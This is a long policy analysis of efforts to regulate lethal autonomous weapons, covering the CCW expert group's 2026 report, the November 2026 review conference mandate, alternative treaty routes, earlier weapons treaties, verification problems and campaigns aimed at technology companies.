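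The hardest phrase to agree on was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". For the campaigns it was already a compromise, because they ask for meaningful human control. The United States, which sees control as guidance rather than a legal duty, objected that states understand the words differently, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records. The United States wanted the group to spell out existing legal duties and the measures that help armies meet them. The objection has some merit, since a standard that every army interprets for itself would not restrain any of them very much. But a treaty could define the standard, which would remove most of the objection.

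As the deadline approached, supporters of a treaty began to worry that governments would give up too much to reach agreement. At the March 2026 session, Belgium's delegate warned against a "consensus spree", in which delegations delete paragraphs until nobody objects to what remains. WILPF repeated the warning in its account of the session. In August, Stop Killer Robots urged governments to make sure the text was "only strengthened, not cut down or weakened".

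### Gathering states, and counting them

At the September 2025 session, Brazil read out a statement on behalf of 42 parties. The written version, by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025), calls the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations of an instrument" and says the 42 are ready to begin. Two observers, Kiribati and Thailand, also supported it. The 42 include Nauru, Germany and two nuclear powers, France and Pakistan, but not the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel or Britain.

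The statement does not specify that the instrument should be legally binding. This probably made it easier for France and Germany to sign, and it allowed both to later propose something less than a fully binding treaty without contradicting the statement.

Stop Killer Robots used the statement to start a running count of governments that said they were ready to negotiate on the text. Its monitoring project kept the count, which had passed 70 by the last session of the expert group, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Campaigners could then show hesitant diplomats that neighbouring governments had already declared their support.

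By November, several figures measuring different things were in circulation. All those below come from Stop Killer Robots, which has an interest in showing a large majority.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 130 | Countries anywhere in the world that have expressed support for a legally binding instrument |
| 98 | States that supported a binding instrument, or were open to negotiating one, halfway through the review conference |
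| Over 70 | States ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, 66 of them CCW parties |
| About a dozen | States that oppose a binding instrument |

The 130 countries outnumber the entire membership of the CCW, so some of them must have no vote in Geneva. A government can also get onto that list by supporting a treaty in general, without accepting the rolling text or the CCW as the place to negotiate. To be counted among the "over 70", a government has to accept a particular text, which is more demanding than general support, but it commits less to a treaty because the text might end up in a declaration instead.

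The count of 98 states covers a single conference, and sources describe it differently. The Stop Killer Robots campaign's headline is *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes the same tally as states "supporting or open to negotiating" such an instrument, which is safer to quote because it is broader.

It is also hard to say who the dozen opponents are and how firmly they object. Press reports on the conference named the United States, Russia, India, Israel, Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey as resisting binding rules or negotiations on them. Some of these governments reject a treaty outright, while others might accept one later or in part. If 130 countries are in favour and a dozen against, roughly fifty have not taken a side, and campaigners seeking new supporters should start with them.

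None of these majorities is enough to adopt a treaty under the consensus rule. They are useful mainly for embarrassing the countries that block a treaty and for preparing for processes that need only a majority of states.

### The report of 4 September 2026

The expert group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September. At the opening, in den Bosch told delegates that their task was to produce a set of elements: "Nothing less, but also nothing more" (United Nations (2026)). They had not finished by Friday evening, so the chair stopped the clock, a diplomatic device for continuing after time has run out, and called everyone back for 7.30 pm. The group adopted its report by consensus that night.

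The United States singled out the definition as a major advance because states had failed to agree on one for more than a decade. Before the adoption, in den Bosch read out the group's understanding of the definition, according to a machine transcript from the United Nations. Whether a system meets the definition depends on what it is capable of doing. The group had considered but not adopted proposals to define autonomous weapons by their purpose or main function, so a manufacturer could not escape the definition by describing a weapon as defensive.

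The chair also explained how specifically humans can choose targets before a system no longer counts as autonomous. Suppose an army sends a drone to attack any tank it finds in a valley. The army has chosen a class of targets, but the drone selects the individual tank, so the definition covers the drone. If officers instead send the drone against a particular tank formation they have identified, they have chosen a "specific group of targets", and the drone may fall outside the definition. This distinction is harder to apply in practice, because a formation can scatter or mix with other vehicles before the drone arrives.

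The report then lists prohibitions and restrictions, which France's delegate took as confirmation of the two-tier approach. It also requires "control and human judgment" so that the use of the weapons complies with international law, and contains measures on testing, risk and accountability. The change in word order from the earlier "human judgement and control" matters because the United States had objected to treating the two as a single standard, and it later praised the report for explaining how they relate to each other. Greece had said during the session that it preferred the earlier wording. Italy's delegate said that people exercise the control "directly or indirectly", which gives armies considerable discretion.

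When the preparatory committee for the review conference met the following week, several delegates said what they thought the report lacked. Another machine transcript from the United Nations records their statements, which can be compared with the December draft.

| December 2025 draft | Delegates on the September report |
|---|---|
| A weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention | Missing, according to France |
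| States should review weapons again after significant modifications | Missing, according to France; the United States said the group had run out of time |
| Testing should include realistic simulations | Technical detail on testing missing, according to France |
| The chain of command should give due regard to ethical considerations | Ethical considerations missing, according to Panama |

The rule on changing missions seems to have been removed or weakened very late in the talks. On the Friday afternoon, Turkey's delegate was still explaining how Turkey understood a paragraph on "mission parameters". Days later, France listed limits on changing those parameters among the things missing from the report.

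Austria's delegate complained that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes to the text at the last minute, but did not name them. Anonymous sources cited in Yu (2026), *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, said that American and Russian diplomats reworked the text in the final 15 hours and removed a requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. Neither word appears in the December draft, so if the account is right, other delegations had restored them during 2026 before they were removed again. The director of Stop Killer Robots, Nicole van Rooijen, also accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Austria's public complaint makes the general story credible, although anonymous sources and a campaigner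 are not neutral witnesses.

Even the wording that stayed in the report may bind states less than it seems to. Turkey stated for the record that "must" in the report only repeats duties a state already has, and that references to control and human judgement create no new standard and do not require constant direct control. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, asks in its subtitle whether the definition is "consensus without agreement". Turkey's statement suggests that the question applies to much of the report.

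The campaigns chose to defend the result anyway. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argued that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations. This was probably the right tactic, because calling the text worthless would have given opponents a reason to say that the subject was not ready for a treaty. The drawback is that missing paragraphs are hard to recover, because the governments that deleted them can refuse to restore them.

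The report recommended that the review conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue, but it did not recommend a treaty.

### Who may speak

Russia's dispute over observers, which had already pushed the 2024 annual meeting into informal session, worsened in 2025. That November the parties met for 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. The campaigns and the 42 governments that had just declared themselves ready to negotiate lost their chance to speak. The parties received the governments' joint paper in writing, but no delegate had to respond to it in public.

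In September 2026 Russia let the preparatory committee confirm its rules of procedure only if observers kept to their specialist subjects and accused no party. Russia's delegate said the decision on the rules would be "null and void" if anyone ignored this condition (United Nations). The chair took note, nobody objected, and the meeting went ahead. Russia added that the arrangement set no precedent, so it could demand something else in November.

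A condition like this is awkward for campaigners even when they are allowed to speak. A campaigner who discussed a Russian drone that killed civilians in Zaporizhzhia would be presenting relevant evidence, but might cause every other observer to lose the right to speak.

Observers had more freedom in the expert group. Stop Killer Robots spoke there in March 2026, and Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch spoke on 1 September. The dispute therefore did less damage to the drafting of the text than to the decision about what to do with it. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that Russia kept observers, including the European Union, out of the review conference, and that the other parties continued the talks informally to get around its objections.

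### What governments proposed for November

In August 2026 the UN and the ICRC renewed their joint appeal for binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, reminded the preparatory committee that Guterres and the ICRC's president saw the review conference as "the clearest path available" to treaty negotiations. Austria and Panama both cited the appeal to support their calls for such negotiations. Russia, the United States and India did not mention the appeal in their statements on autonomous weapons at the same meeting.

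The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, later called for bans on weapons that target people and on weapons whose effects humans cannot understand, predict or control. These bans are close to the two the ICRC wants. Before the conference, the ICRC asked for binding rules within a year, and Pope Leo supported its call.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol to the CCW within one year. Austria had argued in September that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues", and that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. Brazil's delegate told the conference that armies were already using autonomous weapons and that the rules were overdue. Panama had warned that if the parties only wanted to repeat the old discussions, it would propose cutting the expert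 group's meetings from ten days a year to five at most.

**The United States** proposed five more years of work on a non-binding instrument. In a working paper of 4 November, summarised in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), the US argued that states could adopt non-binding rules sooner and update them as technology changes. It also argued that a treaty would create separate legal regimes, because it would apply only to the countries that ratified it, and that nobody had established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate.

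The point about updating is fair, because a treaty written in 2027 might fit the weapons of 2035 badly. But the promise of speed is hard to reconcile with a request for five years. Docherty, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, said states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. Separate legal regimes also exist already, since countries choose which of the CCW's protocols to join and the United States itself has stayed out of Additional Protocol I.

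Russia wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. Its delegate repeated in September that existing law is enough. Russia holds that humans should control the weapons but that each state should decide how. The delegate also claimed that the weapons could make attacks less harmful under humanitarian law, an argument the United States also makes.

**France, Germany and Britain** took positions in between, though news reports describe them differently. Politico, in Stanciuc's summary, reported that France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol, and Britain resisted binding rules. The Guardian, relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), reported that all three preferred a non-binding agreement. Politico's account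 of the French position is more specific, and it fits what France's delegate had said in September, that France could accept a mandate to negotiate but would work towards one that everybody could join. Britain had asked then for a way forward with "broad support" and did not mention a treaty. Switzerland, which held the presidency of the conference, wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining binding and political parts.

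India supported a mandate with enough time for further deliberation, and warned against stigmatising the technology. China asked only for a mandate acceptable to all. According to the Guardian, China, Iran and Ukraine expressed support for or openness to a new protocol during the conference. Ukraine did so even though it has more reason than most states to want these weapons. But a government risks little by supporting talks that it expects another government to block.

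### The conference and its last night

The Seventh Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November under the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, with Peru's ambassador due to chair the committee on autonomous weapons. Russia objected to the agenda that day. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering and not negotiating in good faith, while the American delegates were looking for wording that everyone could accept. Bot Mutiny's account of the Guardian report includes no Russian reply.

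Campaigners tried to make it harder for states to block consensus. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published its count of 98 states. On the Wednesday, the ICRC warned in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that states had to act immediately to preserve human control. The American delegation reported that President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week, but it remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

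On the final day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair over the exclusion of several countries that are not parties to the convention. Russia had aimed the restriction mainly at the European Union, but by then it was causing trouble among governments that had little to do with that dispute.

The talks ran through Friday night. Thöni told reporters that some governments would not accept the word "negotiate", and the meeting settled on "elaborate" (AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026)). A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Negotiators announced the deal at about 4.30 on Saturday morning.

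### The new mandate

The expert group is now "to elaborate by consensus" an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems. It will work through 2027 and 2028 and report in 2028. The decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. Set beside earlier mandates, the wording shows what changed:

| Decision | What the group had to do |
|---|---|
| 2021 | "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
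| 2023 | formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument |

The 2026 wording uses the same verb as the 2021 wording (United Nations, 2022). The advance is that the group now has to produce an instrument, whereas before it had to produce measures or elements.

Losing the word "negotiate" may matter less than the headlines suggested. The UN committee that wrote the 2024 convention on cybercrime had a mandate to "elaborate" it, and produced a treaty. But that mandate specified a convention from the start, while the CCW's new mandate leaves the instrument's legal status to be decided after the drafting is done.

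Switzerland's foreign ministry called the outcome "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament", while the Swiss broadcaster swissinfo called it a "minimal consensus" (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Thöni expects the drafting to settle which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows under regulation. The campaigns have asked for this two-tier approach, though the text may leave out the ban on targeting people that they also want.

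Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and said it set out no clear path to a binding instrument. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch found it disappointing, and the ICRC regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed to "just talk about this for the 14th year". His description is a little unfair, since the group has been drafting since 2024 and now has to complete a text.

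Both sides of the treaty dispute gave something up. The seven governments asked for one year and a binding protocol, and they got two years and no decision on whether the result would be binding. The United States asked for five years and a guarantee that the result would not be binding. Russia wanted further discussion but has to take part in drafting an instrument. On paper, the treaty's supporters did better than the word "collapse" in the Guardian's headline implies.

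The opponents can still take back most of what they conceded, though, because they can object to any sentence of the instrument while the group drafts it. Some apparently did so in the last hours of September's session. The CCW's record is also discouraging. The Guardian noted that it had produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, which is correct except for a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

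In October 2025, Liu, an outside analyst, predicted in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* that treaty negotiations might not begin until after 2026 even if the expert group agreed on a text, because states still disagreed about definitions and human control. The group later agreed on a definition, but negotiations did not begin, which suggests that better drafting alone will not produce a treaty. When the group reports in 2028, the parties will have to decide by consensus whether the instrument should be binding, and Russia or the United States can refuse again, as each did in 2026.

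## Getting round a veto

States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons can negotiate one without consensus. A majority of the CCW's parties can call a special conference, the General Assembly can open negotiations in New York, or willing governments can meet on their own. Any of these routes allows talks to start over the objections of Russia or the United States, but neither country would have to join the resulting treaty.

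### A special conference under the CCW

Article 8 of the CCW allows any party to propose a new protocol in writing. The UN secretary-general, who administers the treaty, then asks the parties whether they want a conference on it. If at least 65 of the 128 parties agree, the conference goes ahead, and states outside the CCW can take part. Stop Killer Robots recommended this route in August 2026 as a fallback in case the review conference produced no mandate to negotiate. The secretary-general has to carry out these steps whatever he or she thinks of the proposal, which could matter after António Guterres, who wanted a binding treaty, leaves office at the end of 2026.

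By August, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the expert group's text, one more than the route requires. But they had not said they would vote for a conference that other parties opposed. The first 42 made a joint statement offering to negotiate "within the CCW", according to Automated Decision Research, and some of them, such as France, probably meant by consensus. If two of the 66 refused, the sponsors would need one more party. A party that doesn't answer the secretary-general's letter doesn't count towards the majority either, so campaigners would have to press dozens of governments to reply.

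A conference called by a majority might still need consensus to adopt a protocol. Under Article 8 it does so "in the same manner as this Convention", which governments adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia could attend and claim a veto on that basis. Supporters could reply that the article does not mention consensus and that a conference sets its own rules of procedure. If they lost that argument, they would face a veto again after a year or more of work. Otherwise, the protocol would enter into force six months after 20 states had accepted it, and would bind only the states that accepted it.

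The parties pay for CCW meetings, and some pay late. In 2017 the expert group had to cancel its first session for lack of money.

### A mandate from the General Assembly

A group of states could instead propose a resolution in the First Committee setting a date and a purpose for treaty negotiations. It would need a majority in the committee and then in the full General Assembly, where opponents might insist on two-thirds. Every UN member could take part in the negotiations, including the more than 60 that have not joined the CCW.

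The treaty banning nuclear weapons came about this way. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted to negotiate it by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions. Governments met in New York for about four weeks in 2017, under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide, and adopted the text that July by 122 votes to 1.

The Assembly can also take over a text that a few countries have blocked elsewhere. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria stopped a UN conference from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty by consensus. Supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. If the expert group drafts an instrument by 2028 and one or two governments then refuse to make it binding, its supporters could also take it to the Assembly. But by then its opponents would have had two years to weaken the wording.

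Timing and money are the main difficulties. The First Committee meets each autumn, and its 2026 votes came before the CCW conference failed to agree on treaty negotiations. A mandate from the 2027 session would probably lead to talks in 2028, when the expert group is due to report, and many governments would prefer to wait for that report. The UN is also short of money. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* reports that the shortage forced delegations in 2025 to consider carefully what their resolutions would cost. A conference of several weeks, with interpreters for six languages, costs far more than another request for a report.

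### How the Assembly has voted

The Assembly's first three resolutions on autonomous weapons asked for much less than a treaty conference. Resolution 78/241, from 2023, asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The British branch of Stop Killer Robots acknowledged in a blog post covered by Computer Weekly that the resolution did not call for negotiations. Resolution 79/62, from 2024, set up the consultations in New York. Stop Killer Robots welcomed them in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) as the first to include all states.

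The UN General Assembly's resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), went a little further. It called on the CCW's parties to complete the expert group's elements "with a view to future negotiations". It set no date for negotiations and did not specify a binding instrument, although it noted that the secretary-general wanted one. It encouraged "further exchanges" without scheduling any. The Assembly thus sent the matter back to the CCW, where Russia and the United States have a veto. In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots called this a "modest approach" and said it was "extremely disappointed" that the text did not launch treaty talks.

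Votes in the table are for, against and abstaining.

| Text | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 78/241 | 164–5–8, November 2023 | 152–4–11, December 2023 |
| 79/62 | 161–3–13, November 2024 | 166–3–15, December 2024 |
| 80/57 | 156–5–8, November 2025 | 164–6–7, December 2025 |
| 2026 text | 163 in favour, October 2026 | Usually votes in December |

Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports the 2026 figure, which is from a committee vote. Support in the committee rose by seven from 156 the year before, but comparing the 163 with the full Assembly's 164 would wrongly suggest a fall. Attendance also affects the totals. The second vote of 2023 had 12 fewer votes in favour than the first, but ten fewer countries took part. Among the countries that voted or abstained in the full Assembly, the share in favour has hardly changed, at 91%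 in 2023, 90% in 2024 and 93% in 2025.

The opposition has changed more than the support. Russia voted against all three resolutions. India voted against the first but not the second. The United States voted for the first two and against the third. Israel, which had not opposed the first two, also voted against the third. Reaching Critical Will links the change in American votes across the committee that year to President Trump's re-election. Losing the American vote makes little difference to the total, but the United States has the largest military budget of any country.

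Governments can vote for these resolutions without supporting a treaty. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that support a binding instrument, at least 34 fewer than voted for resolution 80/57. That resolution leaves the kind of instrument open, so a government that prefers a political declaration could vote for it. A government could also support the principle without accepting any particular rule. Egypt's delegate, after voting for the 2023 text, said that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Almost any government could agree with that, including one that considers its own drones to be under human control.

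Austria and the other sponsors could propose a stronger resolution and accept a smaller majority. They could lose 50 of the 164 votes and still have more than the nuclear treaty's mandate received in 2016. But the states they lost would probably include several that make the weapons or plan to buy them, and the sponsors have so far preferred to keep those states' support.

### A conference of willing states

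Governments can also negotiate outside the UN. One government invites the others, usually with a short declaration that commits participants to the aim of a treaty. The host and a few partners circulate a draft, hold a series of meetings, and finish with a conference where governments can vote if necessary.

By October 1996 the CCW had produced only weak new limits on anti-personnel landmines. That month Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a ban. In November 2006 the CCW's review conference failed to agree on negotiating a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Norway immediately announced its own process, and 107 countries adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. In *An Agenda for Action* (2022), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic used cases like these to argue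 that supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons should leave the CCW for a process with voting and a deadline.

The host has to pay for much of this, including flights for delegates from poorer countries, and must be willing to annoy its allies. Austria would be an obvious candidate, since it sponsors the Assembly resolutions and held an international conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in 2024. Some experienced campaigners are impatient too. Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign for the nuclear treaty and now runs the advocacy group Lex International, described the Geneva outcome as "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

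States that attend such a conference already want a treaty, so the text can be strong. But the treaty does not bind governments that stay away, and diplomats from small countries may have to choose between the new talks and those in Geneva.

### Four earlier weapons treaties

Membership figures are approximate, as of early 2026.

| Treaty | Who led | Who stayed out | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Sweden, with the ICRC | Mostly states with no such weapons; the United States, Russia and China joined | 110 |
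| Landmines, 1997 | Canada, Norway, Austria | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel | 160 |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Norway, Ireland, Austria, New Zealand, Mexico, Peru | The same six, and Ukraine, Turkey and Brazil | 110 |
| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | Austria, Mexico, Ireland, Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria | All nine nuclear-armed states and all of NATO | 75 |

The CCW's parties agreed by consensus to a protocol banning blinding lasers, which is the best evidence that the Geneva talks can work. The United States had been developing lasers that could blind soldiers, but changed its policy weeks before the decision. The protocol bans only lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, so armies could keep the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs. Nobody has documented the large-scale use of a banned laser in war. It is hard to tell how much of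 this is due to the protocol, because armies had never come to rely on these weapons.

Governments could give up blinding lasers without losing much, but they think giving up autonomous weapons would be a greater loss. The expert group also declined in 2026 to define autonomous weapons by their purpose, so negotiators could not easily reuse the formula that kept other lasers out of the ban.

**Landmines.** Members of the mine ban treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. *Landmine Monitor*, the anti-mine campaign's yearly report, recorded more than 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 1999, about 3,500 in 2013 and more than 6,000 in 2024. Mine clearance and the end of several wars explain some of the fall, and new wars in Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine explain much of the rise. The treaty also seems to have influenced countries that never joined.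 Legal trade in these mines almost stopped, and the United States, which last used them on a large scale in 1991, spent years bringing its policy closer to the treaty.

A mine resembles an autonomous weapon in that its victim sets it off, and nobody decides to fire at that moment. The comparison is weaker in other ways. Surgeons had treated mine victims for decades before governments met in Ottawa, and generals were willing to say that mines were of limited use, which few generals say about drones that can find their own targets.

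By the end of 2023, members of the treaty banning cluster munitions had destroyed all their declared stocks, nearly 1.5 million weapons containing about 179 million small bombs. The last American manufacturer, Textron, stopped making them in 2016, although the United States had not joined the treaty. But Russia has used them heavily in Ukraine since 2022, Ukraine has used them too, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023.

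This treaty is the closest procedural precedent because it followed a failure in the CCW. Its content is less helpful to campaigners. The negotiators exempted weapons that release fewer than ten small bombs if each bomb can detect and attack a single target and meets some other conditions. They treated automatic targeting as a way to protect civilians. European armies therefore kept artillery shells that search for tanks from the air, which a new treaty might have to regulate as autonomous weapons.

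The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons shows that a majority of countries can write a treaty over the objections of every country that has the weapon. No country has given up a warhead because of it, though some pension funds and banks have sold their shares in companies that make nuclear weapons. Its members had almost nothing to disarm. Members of a treaty on autonomous weapons would give up more, because drones cost so little that many likely members could otherwise build their own.

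### Countries that have left

Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then left the landmine treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which never joined either treaty. Each country only had to give six months' notice.

A member at war cannot complete its withdrawal from the landmine treaty until the war ends, so in July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The treaty does not provide for suspension, and several members objected.

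These departures weaken the case for a treaty more than the major powers' refusal does. The governments that left had accepted the norm, destroyed their mines and defended the ban for years, but changed their minds when they thought they might have to fight. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure, and probably more, because Ukraine has shown its neighbours how useful drones are. A longer notice period might keep members from leaving, but it would also deter nervous governments from joining.

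Despite the withdrawals, roughly 160 countries remain in the landmine treaty. Most are far from Russia, but Norway, which also borders it, decided in 2025 to stay.

### Does the landmine strategy suit autonomous weapons?

In *How (not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer question the strategy of Stop Killer Robots. They argue that the group took it from campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers, although autonomous weapons differ from both in important ways.

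A mine is a type of object, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to a drone, a ship or a tank, so there is no clear category of weapon to ban. Campaigners against mines could also say that a mine will never be able to tell a child from a soldier, but better sensors could refute the same claim about autonomous weapons. Armies expect large benefits from autonomy, and when Rosert and Sauer wrote, campaigners had no hospital wards full of victims to show to journalists. Rosert and Sauer recommended that campaigners ask for a duty to keep humans in control, instead of a ban on a class of weapons, and rely more on the argument from human dignity.

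The campaign has moved in this direction, and its present policy would ban only two kinds of autonomous weapon. Its name still suggests a simple ban, which may help it recruit supporters but misleads diplomats about what it demands.

The contrast between objects and functions is also less sharp than Rosert and Sauer suggest. The landmine treaty, which gave the ICRC the wording for its draft ban, defines a banned mine by what sets it off. A Claymore, a mine that throws steel balls in one direction, is legal if a soldier fires it by remote control but illegal if a tripwire sets it off. Negotiators thus banned a way of triggering a weapon while leaving the weapon itself legal. Unlike a tripwire, however, a line of code is not visible.

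Campaigners can now point to cases such as the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia, but nobody has a good answer to the argument that autonomous weapons are militarily useful. Armies gave up landmines when they thought they had acceptable substitutes, but drones that can't operate autonomously often fail when jamming cuts their radio link.

### Checking the software

Inspectors can count mines and watch soldiers blow them up, but a drone that can choose its own target may look identical to one that can't. Governments would hesitate to show inspectors the code, because it could reveal how to deceive the weapon, and they could install a different version after the inspectors left.

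Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who favour a ban, proposed a way to check whether a person had chosen the target of an attack in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). An army would record the sensor data and the operator's commands for each attack. It would then compute a hash of the recording (a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the file) and deposit the hash with an international agency. The hash reveals nothing about the attack. If another government later alleged that a machine had chosen the target, the agency could ask to see the recording and check that it produced the same hash.

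This would prove that nobody had edited the recording since the deposit, but not that the recording was genuine or that the army had made one for every attack. The scheme also needs a commander to save data during a battle. The drones that most need checking have no radio link, so their data may be destroyed when they explode. The scheme would work best for large, expensive weapons that return after an attack.

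After a strike, a drone's wreckage, like that in Zaporizhzhia, may be enough to show that the drone meets the expert group's definition, but it rarely shows whether anyone broke the rules on human control. Radio monitoring may reveal whether an operator was sending commands, but it cannot detect commands sent through optical fibre, which some drones use.

Supporters reply that governments have accepted weapons treaties with little verification. The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors. The landmine treaty relies mainly on members reporting on themselves and questioning one another. Thailand questioned Cambodia in 2025, accusing it of laying new mines, which Cambodia denied. Governments could tolerate these arrangements because a country would gain little by secretly keeping a few thousand mines. A cautious defence ministry would want stronger checks on drone software, because an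 army that secretly kept enough for a hundred thousand drones might gain a great deal.

Verification matters most for a treaty among rivals. If Austria, Mexico and New Zealand sign a treaty, each is unlikely to worry that the others are hiding drones. They would worry instead about countries that had not signed, which the treaty's inspectors could not check.

### A treaty without the major powers

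Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman predicted in 2013 that limits on autonomous weapons would appeal to many states that do not fight wars but would have little effect on those likely to use the weapons. The political scientist Adam Bower was more hopeful in *Norms without the Great Powers* (2017), a study of the landmine treaty and the International Criminal Court. He found that a treaty can change what governments regard as acceptable even among powers that reject it, because they still have to explain their conduct to allies and the public.

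The landmine and cluster munitions treaties provide evidence for both sides. American policy on mines moved towards the treaty, and Textron stopped making cluster munitions even though the US government still allowed them. But American restraint lasted while the United States had other ways to fight its wars. When Ukraine ran short of artillery shells in 2023, the United States sent it cluster munitions, and in 2024 it approved landmines as well. Russia's conduct gives almost no support to the idea that a norm binds states that reject it. The influence Bower describes seems real in peacetime and in wars that a government is able to fight carefully, but much weaker in a war for survival.

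Supporters sometimes hope that a treaty will become customary law and so bind the states that reject it. The International Court of Justice held in 1969 that this requires widespread practice, including by the states whose interests the rule specially affects. For autonomous weapons, those states would surely include the United States, Russia and China. A state that persistently objects while a custom is forming is also usually not bound by it. Custom would therefore be a difficult way to bind these three states to a treaty they all reject.

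Such a treaty could still affect more than the countries that would have complied anyway, because many likely members have defence industries or buy drones abroad. Turkey resists binding rules but exports drones to dozens of countries. If enough of those customers joined, Turkish manufacturers would have a commercial reason to build in the controls the treaty required. Members could also refuse to supply parts for banned weapons. This pressure depends on who joins. A treaty with Germany, Brazil and Pakistan, which all said in 2025 that they were ready to negotiate, would affect far more factories than one confined to states that make no weapons.

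Waiting for the major powers is also risky. Activists told the Associated Press in November 2026 that drones able to strike independently had appeared in some conflicts but armies had not yet deployed them widely. If that changes before the expert group reports in 2028, the willing states will be asking their own armed forces to give up a weapon already in service.

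## Pressing companies and their staff

Campaigns that can't persuade a government can still press the companies that supply it. Armed forces buy general-purpose models from a handful of American companies, which also sell to the public and compete for scarce engineers. These companies can change their policies within days, and no foreign government can veto the changes.

Staff petitions work because managers fear losing engineers who are hard to replace. A company that breaks a pledge risks its reputation. Boycotts reduce a company's income from ordinary customers, so they can hurt OpenAI more than Palantir, which sells no chatbot subscriptions to the public. Protests do a company little direct financial harm but draw attention to its contracts. A domestic law would bind every supplier and the armed forces, but campaigners would need a legislative majority to pass it. None of these methods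 does much to stop Russian engineers from building a drone around a commercially available Nvidia computer.

### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to get software that could recognise people and vehicles in drone footage, because its analysts had more footage than they could watch. Google supplied some of the AI. In spring 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter telling their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the company "should not be in the business of war". About 4,000 had eventually signed, and about a dozen people resigned. Google replied that its software only flagged images for human review, but in June it told staff that it would not renew the contract.

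Days later, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. The principles still allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity and training.

Within a few months, the employees had got Google to cancel the contract and adopt a written policy. They had leverage because the contract was worth little to the company and Google's competitors were eager to hire people who understood machine learning. But the project continued without Google. Palantir took over much of the work, and the Maven Smart System, which helped to find targets in Iran in 2026, grew out of the project.

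### The 2018 pledge and Google's change of mind

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute published a pledge not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons. More than 160 companies and other organisations signed it, along with about 2,400 individuals. Signatories included Google DeepMind, its co-founder Demis Hassabis, and Elon Musk.

The pledge has no inspectors and no penalties. It also covers only autonomous weapons, so a company can comply while selling software that ranks people as targets for an officer to approve.

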